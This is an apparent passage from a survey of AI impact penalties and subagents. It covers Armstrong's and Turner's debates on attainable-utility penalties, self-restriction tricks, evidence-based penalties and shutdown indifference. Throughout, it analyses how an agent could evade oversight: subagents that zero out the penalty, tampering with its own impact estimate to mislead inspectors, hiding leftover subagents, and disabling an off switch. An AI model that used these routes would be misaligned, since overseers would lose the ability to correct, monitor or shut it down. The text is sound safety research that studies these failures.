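Their main addition concerns relative reachability. A subagent doesn't break this measure directly, but it allows a gain in power, and Naiff and Goel argue that enough power breaks the measure by itself. A very powerful agent has so many actions available that it can do a lot of damage and still be able to reach almost any state. For example, SA could cut down a forest to build factories and keep the means to put back every tree. As long as the old forest remains reachable, the undiscounted version of relative reachability gives no penalty for its loss. The "no" in the table is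 therefore correct, but it means only that the pair will keep other states reachable, which doesn't help people who wanted to walk in the forest.

Naiff and Goel think extra power also weakens the "twenty billion questions" measure, though apparently by less. That seems plausible, because the measured facts would have to stay the same in the actual world, and being able to restore them later wouldn't count.

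### From gridworlds to the general case

Armstrong writes that the mathematics shows his result is general. The inequalities are general, since they don't depend on grids, buttons or the number of rewards. They prove that a penalty on losses extends to the pair. For gains, they prove only that there is no such guarantee in general. They don't prove that A can always find a subagent to take advantage of this.

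If SA can meet the two conditions, the penalty is zero however powerful SA becomes. But whether a real SA could meet them, and whether A could build it without incurring a large penalty along the way, depends on the environment and the auxiliary rewards. Armstrong acknowledges many constraints, especially with a large set of rewards. Building SA probably uses up resources that A would have needed, and SA has to make up for them. A might also build SA somewhere that blocks A's path.

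He gives several reasons to expect A to succeed anyway. He found workable programs for SA himself, and a very capable A would have many more actions to choose from than a robot on a grid. SA is also intelligent, so it can satisfy several constraints at once in ways a simple machine couldn't. As with the stepwise baseline, D can be above zero as long as it is smaller than it would be for A's other useful plans.

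These are good reasons for concern, but not a proof. The first reason shows only that SA can satisfy the constraints in a few small worlds that Armstrong designed himself. The last is probably the strongest, because it means A can tolerate some errors in SA's design. A large set of rewards may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. The second condition applies to one reward at a time, since A would be asking for only one. The first condition applies to all of them at once, but, as in the stepwise construction, an SA that is pursuing u will rarely exceed its limits.

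Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about how far results from simple worlds carry over to complex ones. The one who told the story of Carl expected that a measure would need specific facts about a complex environment built in to be robust there. Another replied that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments, and that questions of responsibility were a distraction. The later SafeLife experiments partly support the reply, but only for ordinary side effects, not for subagents.

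General theorems about subagents are rare. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) penalizes an agent if it loses its ability to produce electric cars, and discusses extending the penalty to a large set of abilities. Armstrong's inequality should cover penalties on losses like this one. But the 2020 paper calls the mathematical problem of proving safety properties for creating and controlling subagents "still largely open", partly because models with many agents acting in the same world are complex.

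Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a guarantee for agents that can create other agents. One of the design's five objectives is a version of AUP, but the proof doesn't rely on it to restrain subagents. Instead, Nayebi defines the model's explicit action for creating a subagent so that every subagent inherits the original agent's objectives. The theorem would not cover an SA that A assembled from spare parts, with a program of A's choosing.

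## Attempts to repair the power penalty

AUP fails to limit A's power because A can become much better at its own goal while its ability to obtain the auxiliary rewards stays the same. In 2020 Alex Turner, the lead author of the AUP papers, tried to fix this by measuring A's ability to achieve u instead of the auxiliary rewards.

### Using the agent's own goal

Turner started from a version of AUP with one auxiliary reward, worth 1 for every turn on which A is running. Survival serves here as a proxy for power, since an agent that gathers resources or takes over the world also becomes harder to switch off. But A could evade the penalty by building a machine that watches A's behaviour and, whenever A seems to be trying to survive, limits it to the survival time it could have managed before. A's measured ability to survive would then never change, however powerful A became. Armstrong's self-dismantling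 SA uses much the same trick.

Turner proposed applying the penalty to A's ability to achieve u, because A wants power in order to do better at u. If A built a machine that kept this ability low, the machine would defeat A's purpose in building it.

This idea is based on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If that is right, an agent with no reason to gain power has no reason to cause a catastrophe, and the designers don't have to describe human values. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

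Limiting V(s), the attainable utility of u from state s, also limits how well A can do at its real objective, u − μD. Since D is never negative, A can't attain more of u − μD than it can of u. Turner noticed that if V(s) is 0.9 throughout, A's attainable score for the penalised objective could still climb from 0.1 to 0.9, but didn't think this gap mattered much.

### From the first equation to the fifth

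Putting u in place of the auxiliary reward created new problems, and Turner made three more changes to deal with them.

The value of an action includes any reward that A earns on the same turn, so the new penalty would have penalized A for doing its job. Turner removed this reward and compared only what A could attain from the next state onward. A can now collect any amount of reward on the current turn without penalty, provided it doesn't become better able to collect more later. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting as much of u as possible in a single turn is safe.

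Turner next changed how the penalty is scaled. AUP divides the penalty by what A could attain after doing nothing, so the penalty shrinks as A becomes more capable. Turner thought it should grow, if anything. An AI might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. The differences in attainable utility might also all be tiny, because even a superintelligence in a box may expect to get out and do nearly as well. Turner therefore divided by the amount A loses by wasting one turn. If A loses nothing because doing nothing is already its best option, it has to do nothing.

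Finally, Turner stopped counting losses in A's ability to achieve u. A has no incentive to reduce that ability, and many cautious plans involve passing up chances to increase it. Counting losses would also have penalised A for collecting a one-time reward.

The result was Turner's fifth equation:

D(s,a) = max(V(s_a) − V(s_∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s,∅))

Here s_a and s_∅ are the states that follow action a and doing nothing, and Q(s,∅) is what A can attain if it does nothing now and pursues u from the next turn. (In a world with randomness, V(s_a) and V(s_∅) are expected values.)

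For example, suppose A is five moves from a button worth 1, and γ is 0.9. Its attainable utility is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. A step towards the button raises this to 0.656, while waiting leaves it at 0.590, so the top of the fraction is 0.066. The bottom is what A would lose by wasting the turn, which is 0.590 − 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.059. D is therefore about 1.1, and would be at any distance from the button. A step backwards gives D = 0. The penalty in effect compares A's progress on each turn with the best progress it could have made.

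Turner thought that if every catastrophic plan incurred a much larger penalty, perhaps ten times larger, than the most disruptive plan designers would accept, they could safely lower μ until A did something useful.

### The off-switch test

Turner tried the new penalty in the Correction gridworld, where an agent can disable its off switch. The starting version, which used auxiliary rewards and compared each action with a single turn of inaction, disabled the switch whenever μ was 1 or less. Disabling the switch incurred almost no penalty. The agent's only substantial penalty, about μ, came from reaching the goal, which ended the level and left no auxiliary reward to obtain. Reaching the goal was worth 1, so this penalty deterred the agent only when μ was above 1.

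With the fifth equation, the agent disabled the switch only when μ was 0.125 or less. The equation no longer penalized the agent for finishing the level, but it did penalize the moves the agent made on the way there, which were the best available for achieving u.

Designers who lower μ gradually would thus have a wider margin before the agent resists shutdown. But in this gridworld, an agent that leaves the switch alone is shut down before it can finish its task, so an agent that does nothing would also pass. The test therefore can't show whether any value of μ makes an agent both restrained and useful.

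### One turn early or one turn late

The repair still compares A's action with doing nothing on the same turn, so D is zero once SA is running and A does nothing. Turner hoped that A couldn't reach that point without a large penalty, because a subagent that kept A's measured ability down would also limit what A could achieve. A commenter called Ofer found a way around this, and Armstrong sent Turner a version of it.

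Suppose A needs N turns to build SA, and building SA is close to the best thing it can do for u. A starts by writing this program:

- If A finishes SA in N turns, SA restrains A for one turn and then maximises u.
- If A finishes SA in N + 1 turns, SA starts maximising u immediately.

Suppose N is 3, γ is 0.9, and SA needs five turns of work to obtain a reward of 1. If A works without a break, it finishes on turn 3. SA then wastes turn 4 and works from turn 5 to turn 9, when it collects the reward. If A pauses for a turn during construction, it finishes on turn 4, and SA again works from turn 5 to turn 9. The reward is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, in both cases.

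So on each turn that A works on SA, A becomes no better able to achieve u than if it had done nothing. The numerator is therefore zero, which makes D zero.

Turner's bound still holds, but A loses very little by obeying it. A has to make its prospects look no better than they would after a pause, and it can do that by giving up a single turn. This lowers the value of the reward by 10% in the example, and would lower it by 0.4% with γ = 0.996, as in the original gridworld tests.

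The rule about doing nothing slightly complicates the construction. If building SA were A's best option, pausing would be equally good, so the denominator would be zero and A would have to pause. Armstrong assumes only that building SA is close to the best option. An option slightly better than building SA then keeps the denominator above zero, so A can continue.

Turner listed the counterexample among the remaining problems and found it interesting that the weakness had moved. Without the auxiliary rewards, A had to exploit the exact way the penalty measured inaction.

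### What other researchers objected to

In an online exchange with Turner, Krakovna argued that the repair was a bad impact measure even apart from subagents. One of her worries, which she credited to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, was that it sets the task and the penalty directly against each other, so the agent would either do nothing or simply optimise u, depending on μ.

The button example shows this. Every move towards the button adds about 1.1μ to the penalty, and A can't reach it without those moves. A goes straight to the button if μ is low and stays put if μ is high. A detour around something fragile would only add to the penalty, because A would need extra moves towards the button to make up the lost ground, each adding the same amount. So in this small world the penalty never makes A more careful about how it reaches its goal. Krakovna wanted a test with three possible behaviours: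 putting a strawberry on a plate, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. To pass, Turner's agent would have to choose the first for some value of μ, rather than only switch between the other two.

Shah also doubted that A's ability to achieve u is a good measure of its power. If A foresees everything and plans to take over a factory on Thursday, its attainable utility on Monday already includes what it will do with the factory. The takeover then raises that utility only by bringing the reward closer, so in a sense A already had the power on Monday. Auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because A isn't pursuing them, and its ability to obtain them changes as it pursues something else. Without them, Shah thought, the penalty was more like satisficing than a limit on power. Turner agreed that an ideal agent never expects its own attainable utility to change, and became more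 pessimistic about finding a clean definition of "don't gain power".

The two also disagreed about whether it makes sense to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. It is even less clear what the instruction would mean for an AI that is supposed to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions but still thought the idea had some merit.

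The most concrete objection was that the penalty could miss harmful side effects. Krakovna imagined an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks makes it better at this, so it is penalized. If it carelessly lets a virus escape and causes a pandemic, it isn't penalized, because its ability to design viruses doesn't improve. Ordinary AUP might at least penalize the pandemic, because many of its auxiliary rewards would become harder to obtain.

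Turner accepted that the repair would do badly in SafeLife but thought it was meant for a different problem, since SafeLife contains nobody for the agent to take power from. Turner wanted to deal with power first, reasoning that a superintelligent AI would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it. That reply works for harm that people can notice and punish in time, but not for the virus. Krakovna pointed out that pandemics and accidental nuclear wars don't require anybody to take over the world.

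By the end of the exchange, Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against the equations, and suggested that random rewards or a different baseline might help. Turner still saw a 65% chance that, for superhuman AI, penalizing A's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalizing its other abilities. Turner put the chance that any simple formula prevents catastrophe at 25%.

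Turner later added a more basic caveat, that the work had treated a reward function as if it specified an agent's goal. Turner came to see this as a serious misconception, because reward mainly determines how training changes an AI, and the resulting AI need not want the reward. This also weakens the mathematical argument, which limits how well A can achieve u. If training produces an agent that wants something else, the agent could become much better at getting that while V(s) hardly changed.

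### An agent that cannot turn

According to Armstrong, both versions of the penalty fail because they depend on what A *could* do in future, which A can change by restricting itself. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives an example in which A does this without a subagent. On the grid where a short corridor runs past the red button, A first makes itself unable to turn while it is walking. It can then go straight down the corridor to the blue button, and its attainable utility for the red button never rises because it can't turn towards it.

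A penalty that also counted losses would catch this crude version, because A has made the red button harder to reach. To avoid that penalty, A would need a restriction that left its ability unchanged. A subagent makes this easier by allowing what Armstrong calls "very fine manipulation of the restrictions". Turner's repair counts only gains, so it drops the penalty on losses, which is the half of AUP that Armstrong had found to work against subagents.

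Armstrong compares the trick to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. Odysseus did this because he expected to be tempted, whereas A has no interest in the red button and would never have turned towards it. A rules out that move because the penalty depends on the move being available.

Turner basically agreed with the diagnosis and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself.

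### Penalties that change an agent's preferences over time

An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it now wants something different from what it will want later. Such an agent may give up resources to limit its own future choices, and others can exploit it by trading with it before and after its preferences change. Armstrong gives an example with another pair of buttons, using AUP with the stepwise baseline. The robot starts seven moves from a red button, which is worth 1 and serves only to measure impact, and eight moves from a blue button, which is its goal and is worth 2. In this example, γ = 0.9 and μ = 1.

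The direct route passes within three moves of the red button. The robot's attainable utility for that button rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and then falls back, for a total penalty of 0.50 if penalties are left undiscounted, as Armstrong does. The blue button is worth 2 × 0.9⁸, or 0.86, so the route's net value is 0.36. A second route stays further from the red button but takes 46 moves, and its net value is below zero.

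Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for 31 turns. It can't reach the red button without moving south, so it could at best go to a nearby square and wait for the block to end. That would take 34 turns, so its attainable utility falls to 0.03. The robot incurs a single penalty of 0.45 for this. From then on, its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red button, so it walks directly to the blue one without further penalty. The total is 0.41, which is better than taking the direct route without the block.

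The starting-state and inaction baselines similarly give the robot an incentive to make sure it can never reach the red button in fewer than seven moves, because it started seven moves away.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) considers whether the inconsistency arises because the stepwise baseline resets every turn or because the penalty involves a search over everything the agent might do. It concludes that the search is the cause. Without such a search, a measure depends only on the state of the world and perhaps the previous state, so it works like an ordinary reward function, which gives an agent no reason to limit its own future choices. This fits the earlier result that subagents don't undermine twenty billion questions with an inaction baseline, since that measure doesn't refer to A's options.

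Armstrong adds that the distinction is partly a matter of wording. "The robot can't go south" could mean that it has one fewer action, or that the world is in a state where going south has the same effect as standing still. Under the second description, the robot's preferences are consistent over time, but it still puts itself into that state. So moving the restriction from the list of actions to the description of the world doesn't solve the problem.

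A commenter on the post, sudhanshu_kasewa, questioned whether an agent could ever restrict itself through an act that its model of the world leaves out. A robot that breaks its own legs has done something in the world, so a model that omits this is inaccurate. The commenter also asked how the restriction would enter the penalty calculation. If a message from A is enough, A could promise to follow whichever policy achieves its goal with the smallest penalty. The calculation would then ignore all of A's other options, and the penalty would become ineffective. Designers can avoid that by counting only physical restrictions, but this would count a disobedient SA as well as locked wheels, since both are physical.

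### One flaw or many

Armstrong expected the search for a better impact measure to fail, at least for superintelligent AI. He felt that all such measures failed for the same reason, though he couldn't say what it was. This feeling came from years of building and breaking them. He had known that subagents would be a problem for AUP long before he could show it formally. He still gave AUP some credit, because a counterexample had been harder to find than usual and he hadn't expected one part of it, which prevents A from losing power, to survive.

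Turner drew the opposite lesson from the same history. Critics had repeatedly said that some problem doomed AUP, and the problem had then turned out to be a fixable design choice. Turner invoked Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after k successes in k attempts as (k + 1)/(k + 2). If researchers had solved all five previous problems, for instance, the rule would give the sixth a 6/7 chance of being solvable.

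The rule assumes that the problems are similar, but they probably aren't. People tend to solve easier problems first, and this one had survived all of Turner's other improvements. Turner admitted that this was some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder. The repair changed the choice of reward, the scale, and whether losses count. All five equations still calculate what A could attain by searching over its possible actions, the feature Armstrong blames. Success with the other features is only weak evidence that anyone can fix this one while keeping the rest of AUP.

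Armstrong has the better argument about penalties for gaining power. His broader intuition about all impact measures has less support, because the diagnosis he could state doesn't apply to measures that ignore A's options. Those measures have other faults, such as gaps in the list of facts they cover, but it isn't obvious that these faults have the same cause.

### Later designs

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) returns to a range of objectives and models side effects as a game in which the agent learns its true objective only after it has begun to act. An Uber driver without a passenger is in this position, and does well to wait where many likely customers are easy to reach. The agent does best by balancing the reward it expects given its initial uncertainty against preserving its ability to achieve a range of plausible objectives.

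An agent in this game has a better reason not to restrict itself than an AUP agent has, because someone will actually ask it to pursue one of the objectives. It will do badly if, for example, it has locked its wheels. But more power would help it with almost any request, so the game, like a penalty on losses of power, gives it no reason to avoid gaining power.

Nayebi uses a version of AUP that largely avoids searching over the agent's options. Each auxiliary function scores the state of the world, and the penalty is the average change in expected score compared with one turn of inaction:

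D = (1/k) Σ |E(u_i after doing nothing) − E(u_i after the action)|

One of these functions is the probability that something in the environment switches the agent off within a set number of turns if the agent does nothing in the meantime. The agent can't improve this score by giving up moves, because the calculation already assumes it makes none. Another function measures whether the agent's objectives are still the ones its designers gave it. Nayebi also fixes the weights so that even a small reduction in impact outweighs anything the agent could gain on its task, which removes the need to search for a suitable μ.

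However, the comparison is still with inaction on the latest turn. If designers include doing nothing among the agent's actions in the multi-turn version of the model, an agent that had already built SA from spare parts could still escape the penalty by doing nothing.

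## Subagents left behind when the limit fails

An influence limit lets A keep its subagents as long as they have little influence. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong worries that the definition of low influence may have holes, in which case "it would be less than ideal to have any remaining subagents hanging about". For example, D was low enough for A to build the helper program that sorted messages for the spam filter. If the limit later fails, the owners have to stop two programs instead of one, and a more ambitious A might have left thousands of subagents.

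### How a limit can fail

The penalty may never have applied to the helper itself. D is part of A's objective, so it restrains the helper only through A's forecast of what the helper will do. If that forecast is wrong, nothing in the helper's own program restrains it. *Low impact* asks whether a subagent built by a low-impact AI would also be low impact. Yudkowsky sees no obvious problem if the restraint comes from A's goals, but worries more if it comes from the way A searches for plans. For example, an AI that never considers large plans has no reason to build subagents with the same limit. Copying D into the subagent may not help either. In the teleporter world, SA had the same penalty as A, but the penalty referred to A's abilities and so did not restrain SA.

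Switching A off causes a different problem, because it ends A's supervision of the helper. While A is running, it has a reason to stop the helper from doing unexpected damage, but after shutdown nobody recalculates D. Shutdown doesn't cancel the penalty. With the inaction baseline, the helper exists in only one of the two worlds, so A has already counted what the helper will do after A is gone.

Yudkowsky describes *abortable* plans, which people could call off halfway with little lasting effect. For example, an AI painting a car pink with self-replicating nanomachines would give each nanomachine a quiet self-destruct button. The same precaution would help with leftover subagents if every one of them has a button that still works.

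The limit can also fail years later, when A or a subagent learns something new. Suppose D counts the variables that A affects. An AI with a crude picture of the world may think that most of its actions affect only a few. Once it knows more physics, it realises that every action very slightly moves every particle in its future. All plans then have the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences its choices. Yudkowsky warns that this might happen only after the AI is too intelligent for anyone to shut down. A more capable AI also has new loopholes, such as editing people's brains so that they don't notice a change.

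Naiff and Goel point out that people's ideas of impact change in the same way. Someone who loses their faith will stop thinking that private blasphemy has a great impact. Designers would have to watch for such changes in each subagent, since each may learn different things. If they correct a fault in A's definition of impact, the copies A has already given its subagents will still contain the fault.

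### Tampering with the estimate

A could also alter P′, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's name for the part of A that calculates D. Whether A gains from this depends on how the designers defined D. Suppose μ = 1 and a plan has u = 1 and D = 500, so U = −499. A considers first changing P′ so that it outputs zero. If D is defined as the impact A foresees now, the plan with this added step still scores −499, because A can foresee what will happen regardless of what the altered P′ outputs. If D is defined as the final output of P′, the plan scores 1.

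Designers would prefer the definition based on what A foresees now, but they may not know which definition they have written. Armstrong and Levinstein give two reasons for this. Some of the estimating might happen outside the part of the AI labelled P′. The AI also processes its inputs before they reach P′, and a carelessly defined penalty might change when that processing changes. For example, a filter that discarded every photograph of a factory would lower D without changing P′.

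They also mention a more general difficulty. A utility function scores outcomes, whereas the AI calculates D from its own probabilities. They argue that any goal that isn't a utility function is unstable, meaning an agent that has one will try to change it. Armstrong planned to study what these goals become when an agent can rewrite itself, in the hope of preserving the low-impact part.

Naiff and Goel compare this with *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that generates its reward. They think the incentive is greater here, because an agent that has fooled itself about its impact can pursue its real goals in the world instead of just receiving a better reward signal. They found little research on the problem.

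If A uses one model of the world to predict both paperclips and side effects, deceiving itself by distorting that model will normally also make it worse at producing paperclips. A could avoid much of this loss by giving the accurate model to a subagent, SA, and keeping the distorted one for calculating D. If the designers then inspected A, they would find an AI that expected to have very little impact.

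### After a failed ban and after a failed limit

Bans on subagents can fail in similar ways, but they leave different things running.

| What happens | Left running under a ban | Left running under an influence limit |
|---|---|---|
| SA escapes the restriction from the start | An SA that the definition missed, with no limit on its influence | An SA whose influence D missed, and any harmless subagents |
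| People switch A off | Nothing, if the ban has worked | Every subagent that A built and kept |
| A hole opens later | Whatever A builds after that | The same, and every earlier subagent |
| A alters its own estimates | Whatever A builds after that | The same, and every earlier subagent |

(The last row applies to a ban because A has to judge whether each of its plans would create a subagent, and it could alter that judgement too.)

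In the last three rows, the ban leaves less behind, which is another form of Armstrong's worry. But these rows assume that the ban worked until then, and the top row is probably the most likely case under a ban. As Armstrong argued in 2016, an imperfect definition of a subagent gives A an incentive to build something just outside it. A then has an unlimited subagent designed not to look like one. Under an influence limit, A usually has no reason to disguise its helpers, so the designers can at least keep a list of them.

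Designers could use both restrictions, banning the obvious cases, such as copies of A's program, and relying on D for everything else. The ban wouldn't have to be complete, and there would be fewer subagents to find if D failed. But the owners would lose some useful helpers, and A might replace an ordinary helper program with a company or a thousand scattered scripts, which would be harder to track down.

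Combining a ban on subagents with an impact penalty works better if the ban doesn't depend on a definition of "subagent", as with a strict limit on the AI's outputs. If an AI could output only a pair of coordinates and its impact penalty failed, it would probably leave no subagents behind. But outputs can be limited this strictly only for narrow tasks.

### A penalty for leaving evidence

In 2015, Armstrong preferred to make A try to be undetectable in the future, which he called "probably the most promising" way to control subagents. An idle subagent has almost no influence, so an ordinary influence limit lets A leave it running, but it is still evidence that A existed.

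*Reduced impact AI* explains this using a slice of the future about a metre thick, made up of every point fifty years from now. Anything going from the present to a point sixty years away must cross it. S is all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle, slightly blurred because an ideal observer might otherwise be able to work out the entire past. The AI works in a private room for an hour. The designers then overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously, so that in principle the AI could leave no trace.

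A then imagines an observer with almost unlimited time and memory who examines S and tries to tell whether A was ever on. The penalty is

D = E′( P(S | X, b) / P(S | not-X, b) )

Here X means that A was turned on, b is what was known about the world beforehand, P is the ideal observer's probability, and E′ is A's own estimate of the average.

Suppose the slice records only whether the town council approved its factory, and SA's lobbying has again raised the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.8. Approval is 1.6 times as likely with A on as with A off, and rejection is 0.4 times as likely. The expected ratio is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. The expected ratio would be 1 if A had changed nothing, so the penalty rises with A's impact, as it should.

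An impact penalty based on a ratio can become very large when the denominator is close to zero, a problem Yudkowsky pointed out when he saw such a penalty on a whiteboard. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that A will leave a trace that is a trillion times likelier with A on than with A off. That chance alone adds a million to the expected ratio, so A would spend all its effort on making such traces even less likely. Taking the logarithm of the ratio before averaging would reduce the contribution to about 0.00003.

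Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 paper starts with a difference instead of a ratio:

D = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | not-X, b)| )

where g is what happens in the slice. They want D to be zero, but they note that an ideal observer who sees the whole slice might always detect A, however little it did. The formula also has the same weakness as the maximum over cells in twenty billion questions, because any exact description of the slice is extremely improbable.

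### How much evidence the observer needs

To deal with an observer who can always detect A eventually, Armstrong and Levinstein ask how soon it does so. For a random sample of the slice, ρ is the smallest share of the data for which

E′( P(sample | X, b) / P(sample | not-X, b) ) > 10

or for which the inverse ratio passes 10.

As an invented example, suppose the slice contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no without A. A careful plan raises the chance of yes from 50% to 53% for every fact. Each fact the observer sees then multiplies the expected ratio by 0.53 × 1.06 + 0.47 × 0.94 = 1.0036, and the ratio passes 10 after 641 facts, so ρ = 0.641. If a takeover instead makes every answer yes, each fact doubles the ratio, which reaches 16 after four facts, so ρ = 0.004.

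Armstrong and Levinstein use this share as the penalty itself, which gives it the wrong sign. The share is large when A's impact is small, so an AI that subtracts it will prefer to be detected quickly. The table shows the effect with μ = 0.1, along with one possible correction. (If A does nothing, the ratio never passes 10, so ρ is set to 1.)

| Invented plan | u | ρ | U if D = ρ | U if D = 1/ρ − 1 |
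|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.6 | 0.641 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Takeover | 1 | 0.004 | 1.00 | −23.9 |

A takes over under the formula as printed but chooses the careful plan once the formula is corrected. The mistake doesn't affect the idea behind the measure, and an earlier version avoids it.

Armstrong developed that version with Yudkowsky and described it in *Reduced impact in practice* (2014). Clippy, the paperclip maximiser, runs in a shielded room. In a similar room, a simple program calculates the digits of the number e and is then deleted. By this standard, Clippy has low impact if an observer fifty years later would need as much random data to determine, at odds of 90 to 1, whether Clippy was on as to determine whether the harmless program was. The harmless program will also have left some evidence, such as a little radiation, so Clippy doesn't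 have to be undetectable.

Armstrong noted that this could fail in an obvious way if Clippy took over, found out whether the harmless program had run, and wrote the answer all over the universe. Evidence about both programs would then be equally easy to find. He suggested counting only evidence about the harmless program that isn't also evidence about Clippy, but thought this needed more work.

### Would A remove its subagents?

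If the penalty works as intended, A doesn't need a definition of a subagent to remove one. It removes SA for the same reason that it removes spare parts and footprints. It is less clear whether A would do so early and thoroughly enough to be safe.

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* objected that the AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that this would be extraordinarily difficult. The AI would have to rebuild the art and engineering that people would have produced in those years, and create people with false memories. It would also have to catch the light that had already left the solar system, and if it used mirrors, it would have to hide those too. He suggested making the data less blurred further from Earth, so that escaping light would be even harder to hide. The commenter agreed but said the AI could make the task easier,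 perhaps by letting the comet break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth for 49 years.

Armstrong's answer works best against a subagent that has transformed the world. A program that runs quietly on a few computers and deletes itself in the 49th year has far less to undo. It could therefore still be running if a hole opened in the limit at any point in almost half a century. Armstrong chose fifty years so that the traces inside the room could fade. An earlier slice would help, and he thought the date could be closer if the room's end were more destructive.

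SA might also wait until the date has passed. The commenter proposed a second slice at sixty years, and Armstrong suggested examining the whole period between the two. SA can't avoid these slices by leaving on a spacecraft, because they cover all of space, though it could if designers saved effort by examining only the Earth. But a random sample can miss something small. If SA is dormant in a probe the size of a suitcase, the observer may need nearly all the data to find it, in which case ρ will be close to 1.

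Another commenter suggested that A could leave a message for a much later AI, hidden too well for the observer to find. Armstrong answered that this requires a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. His answer is less reassuring if the message is a subagent's program, since it would need only a computer to run on.

A could also leave obvious evidence that points to somebody else. One commenter wondered whether the AI could convince the observer that a different project had built a similar AI. The formula limits this, because the observer considers how likely such a project was without A. But suppose there was a 20% chance that another AI would have covered the planet with identical factories. If A does so, the factories are at most 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely with A on as with A off. The ratio never reaches 10, even if the observer sees everything, so A gets the same score as if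 it had done nothing. This loophole is largest when several groups are close to building dangerous AIs.

The same commenter suggested that the AI might attack the observer through the data, for example with a message that damages any mind that reads it. Armstrong thought the physical attacks wouldn't work, because the observer exists only as a calculation, but he thought the general point was worth considering.

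### The cost of hiding

Removing evidence can require a lot of power. *Low impact* describes an AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it. In another example, the AI paints cars with nanomachines that quietly build a weather-control system, so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. The nanomachines would be subagents that A built to keep its measured impact low. A penalty on evidence might similarly lead A to create a large cleaning crew, whose last members would have to remove themselves. The bound on u helps here, as it does with twenty billion questions, because A doesn't need a cleaning crew if it leaves no evidence to remove.

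An AI that tries to leave no evidence is also harder to supervise, because that evidence includes logs, recordings and staff memories. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI can safely add a few paperclips to a large stream, particularly if people have been "sloppy about keeping records". But the owners would rely on careful records to notice that a subagent was still running. Yudkowsky doubts that people should want an AI's effects to be unnoticeable, since if an AI paints a car pink, the owner is supposed to see that it is pink.

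Designers could exempt the records from the penalty. Armstrong considers exempting a camera feed, though he warns that watching a superintelligent AI on video isn't safe. The exemption would remove A's reason to destroy the recordings, but not its reason to hide subagents from every instrument that wasn't exempt. If the penalty then failed, the owners would be looking for subagents that A had spent years making hard to find. An ordinary influence limit would leave more subagents behind, but they would probably be easier to find.

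### Many AIs with little impact each

All of these measures test one AI at a time, so they can miss the combined impact that Armstrong and Levinstein warn about. Suppose people build 1,000 AIs separately, and each adds 0.0003 to the chance that the council approves its factory. For each AI, D is 0.0003, and with μ = 10 the penalty is only 0.003. Together they add 0.3 to the chance, and a single AI that did the same would incur a penalty of 3.

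Armstrong and Levinstein's patch is to make the AIs indifferent to one another. This should remove any reason for the AIs to work together, but it doesn't stop small effects from adding up by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein distrust patches because people stop patching an idea when they can't think of further problems, which may be long before the idea is safe.

Each of the 1,000 AIs might also leave behind one quiet subagent that its own penalty allows. If the AIs share a design, the same flaw could appear in all the subagents at about the same time. Designers could instead compare the actual world with one in which none of the AIs had ever run, so that D measured their total impact. But each AI would then incur a penalty for what the others did, which would give it a reason to interfere with them.

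## Requiring subagents to inherit the restriction

Leftover subagents would be much less dangerous if people could stop each of them as easily as they could stop the AI that made it. Designers could then let A create subagents freely, provided every one accepted correction. Of the things Armstrong's 2016 list proposes restricting, this approach limits subagents' independence but not their existence or influence.

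### The requirement

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote, lists five conditions for an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent the press, have no reason to cause it, build only subagents and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The condition on subagents has to cover any subagents they build, or the AI could have an obedient subagent build a disobedient one.

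Soares and colleagues tried to meet these conditions with a version of utility indifference, the method that compensates an AI for being shut down. Let u be A's ordinary goal and u_S a goal that rewards a proper shutdown. If nobody presses the button, A scores u. If somebody does, A scores u_S plus

compensation = E(u if nobody presses) − E(u_S if somebody presses)

In their example, A is starting a construction project and has to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines safely to a halt when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more work. Suppose u is 99 with this software and 100 without it. The designers have also set u_S to −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press. (These numbers are invented.)

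| Software | Score if nobody presses | u_S after a press | Compensation | Score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

A writes the software that ignores the button because the compensation cancels the punishment. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how large the punishment is or how little A gains in u.

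They consider this fault hard to fix. Until someone presses the button, the compensation makes A behave exactly like an AI that cares only about u and expects the button never to be pressed. Such an AI would devote no resources to making its machines stoppable. Telling A to preserve shutdown above all else would cause a different problem, because A might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut everything down.

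Soares and colleagues also doubt that designers should simply penalise A for building agents without shutdown buttons, because if A still has a reason to want such agents, it will search for one that the penalty doesn't cover. They would prefer an AI that has no reason to search.

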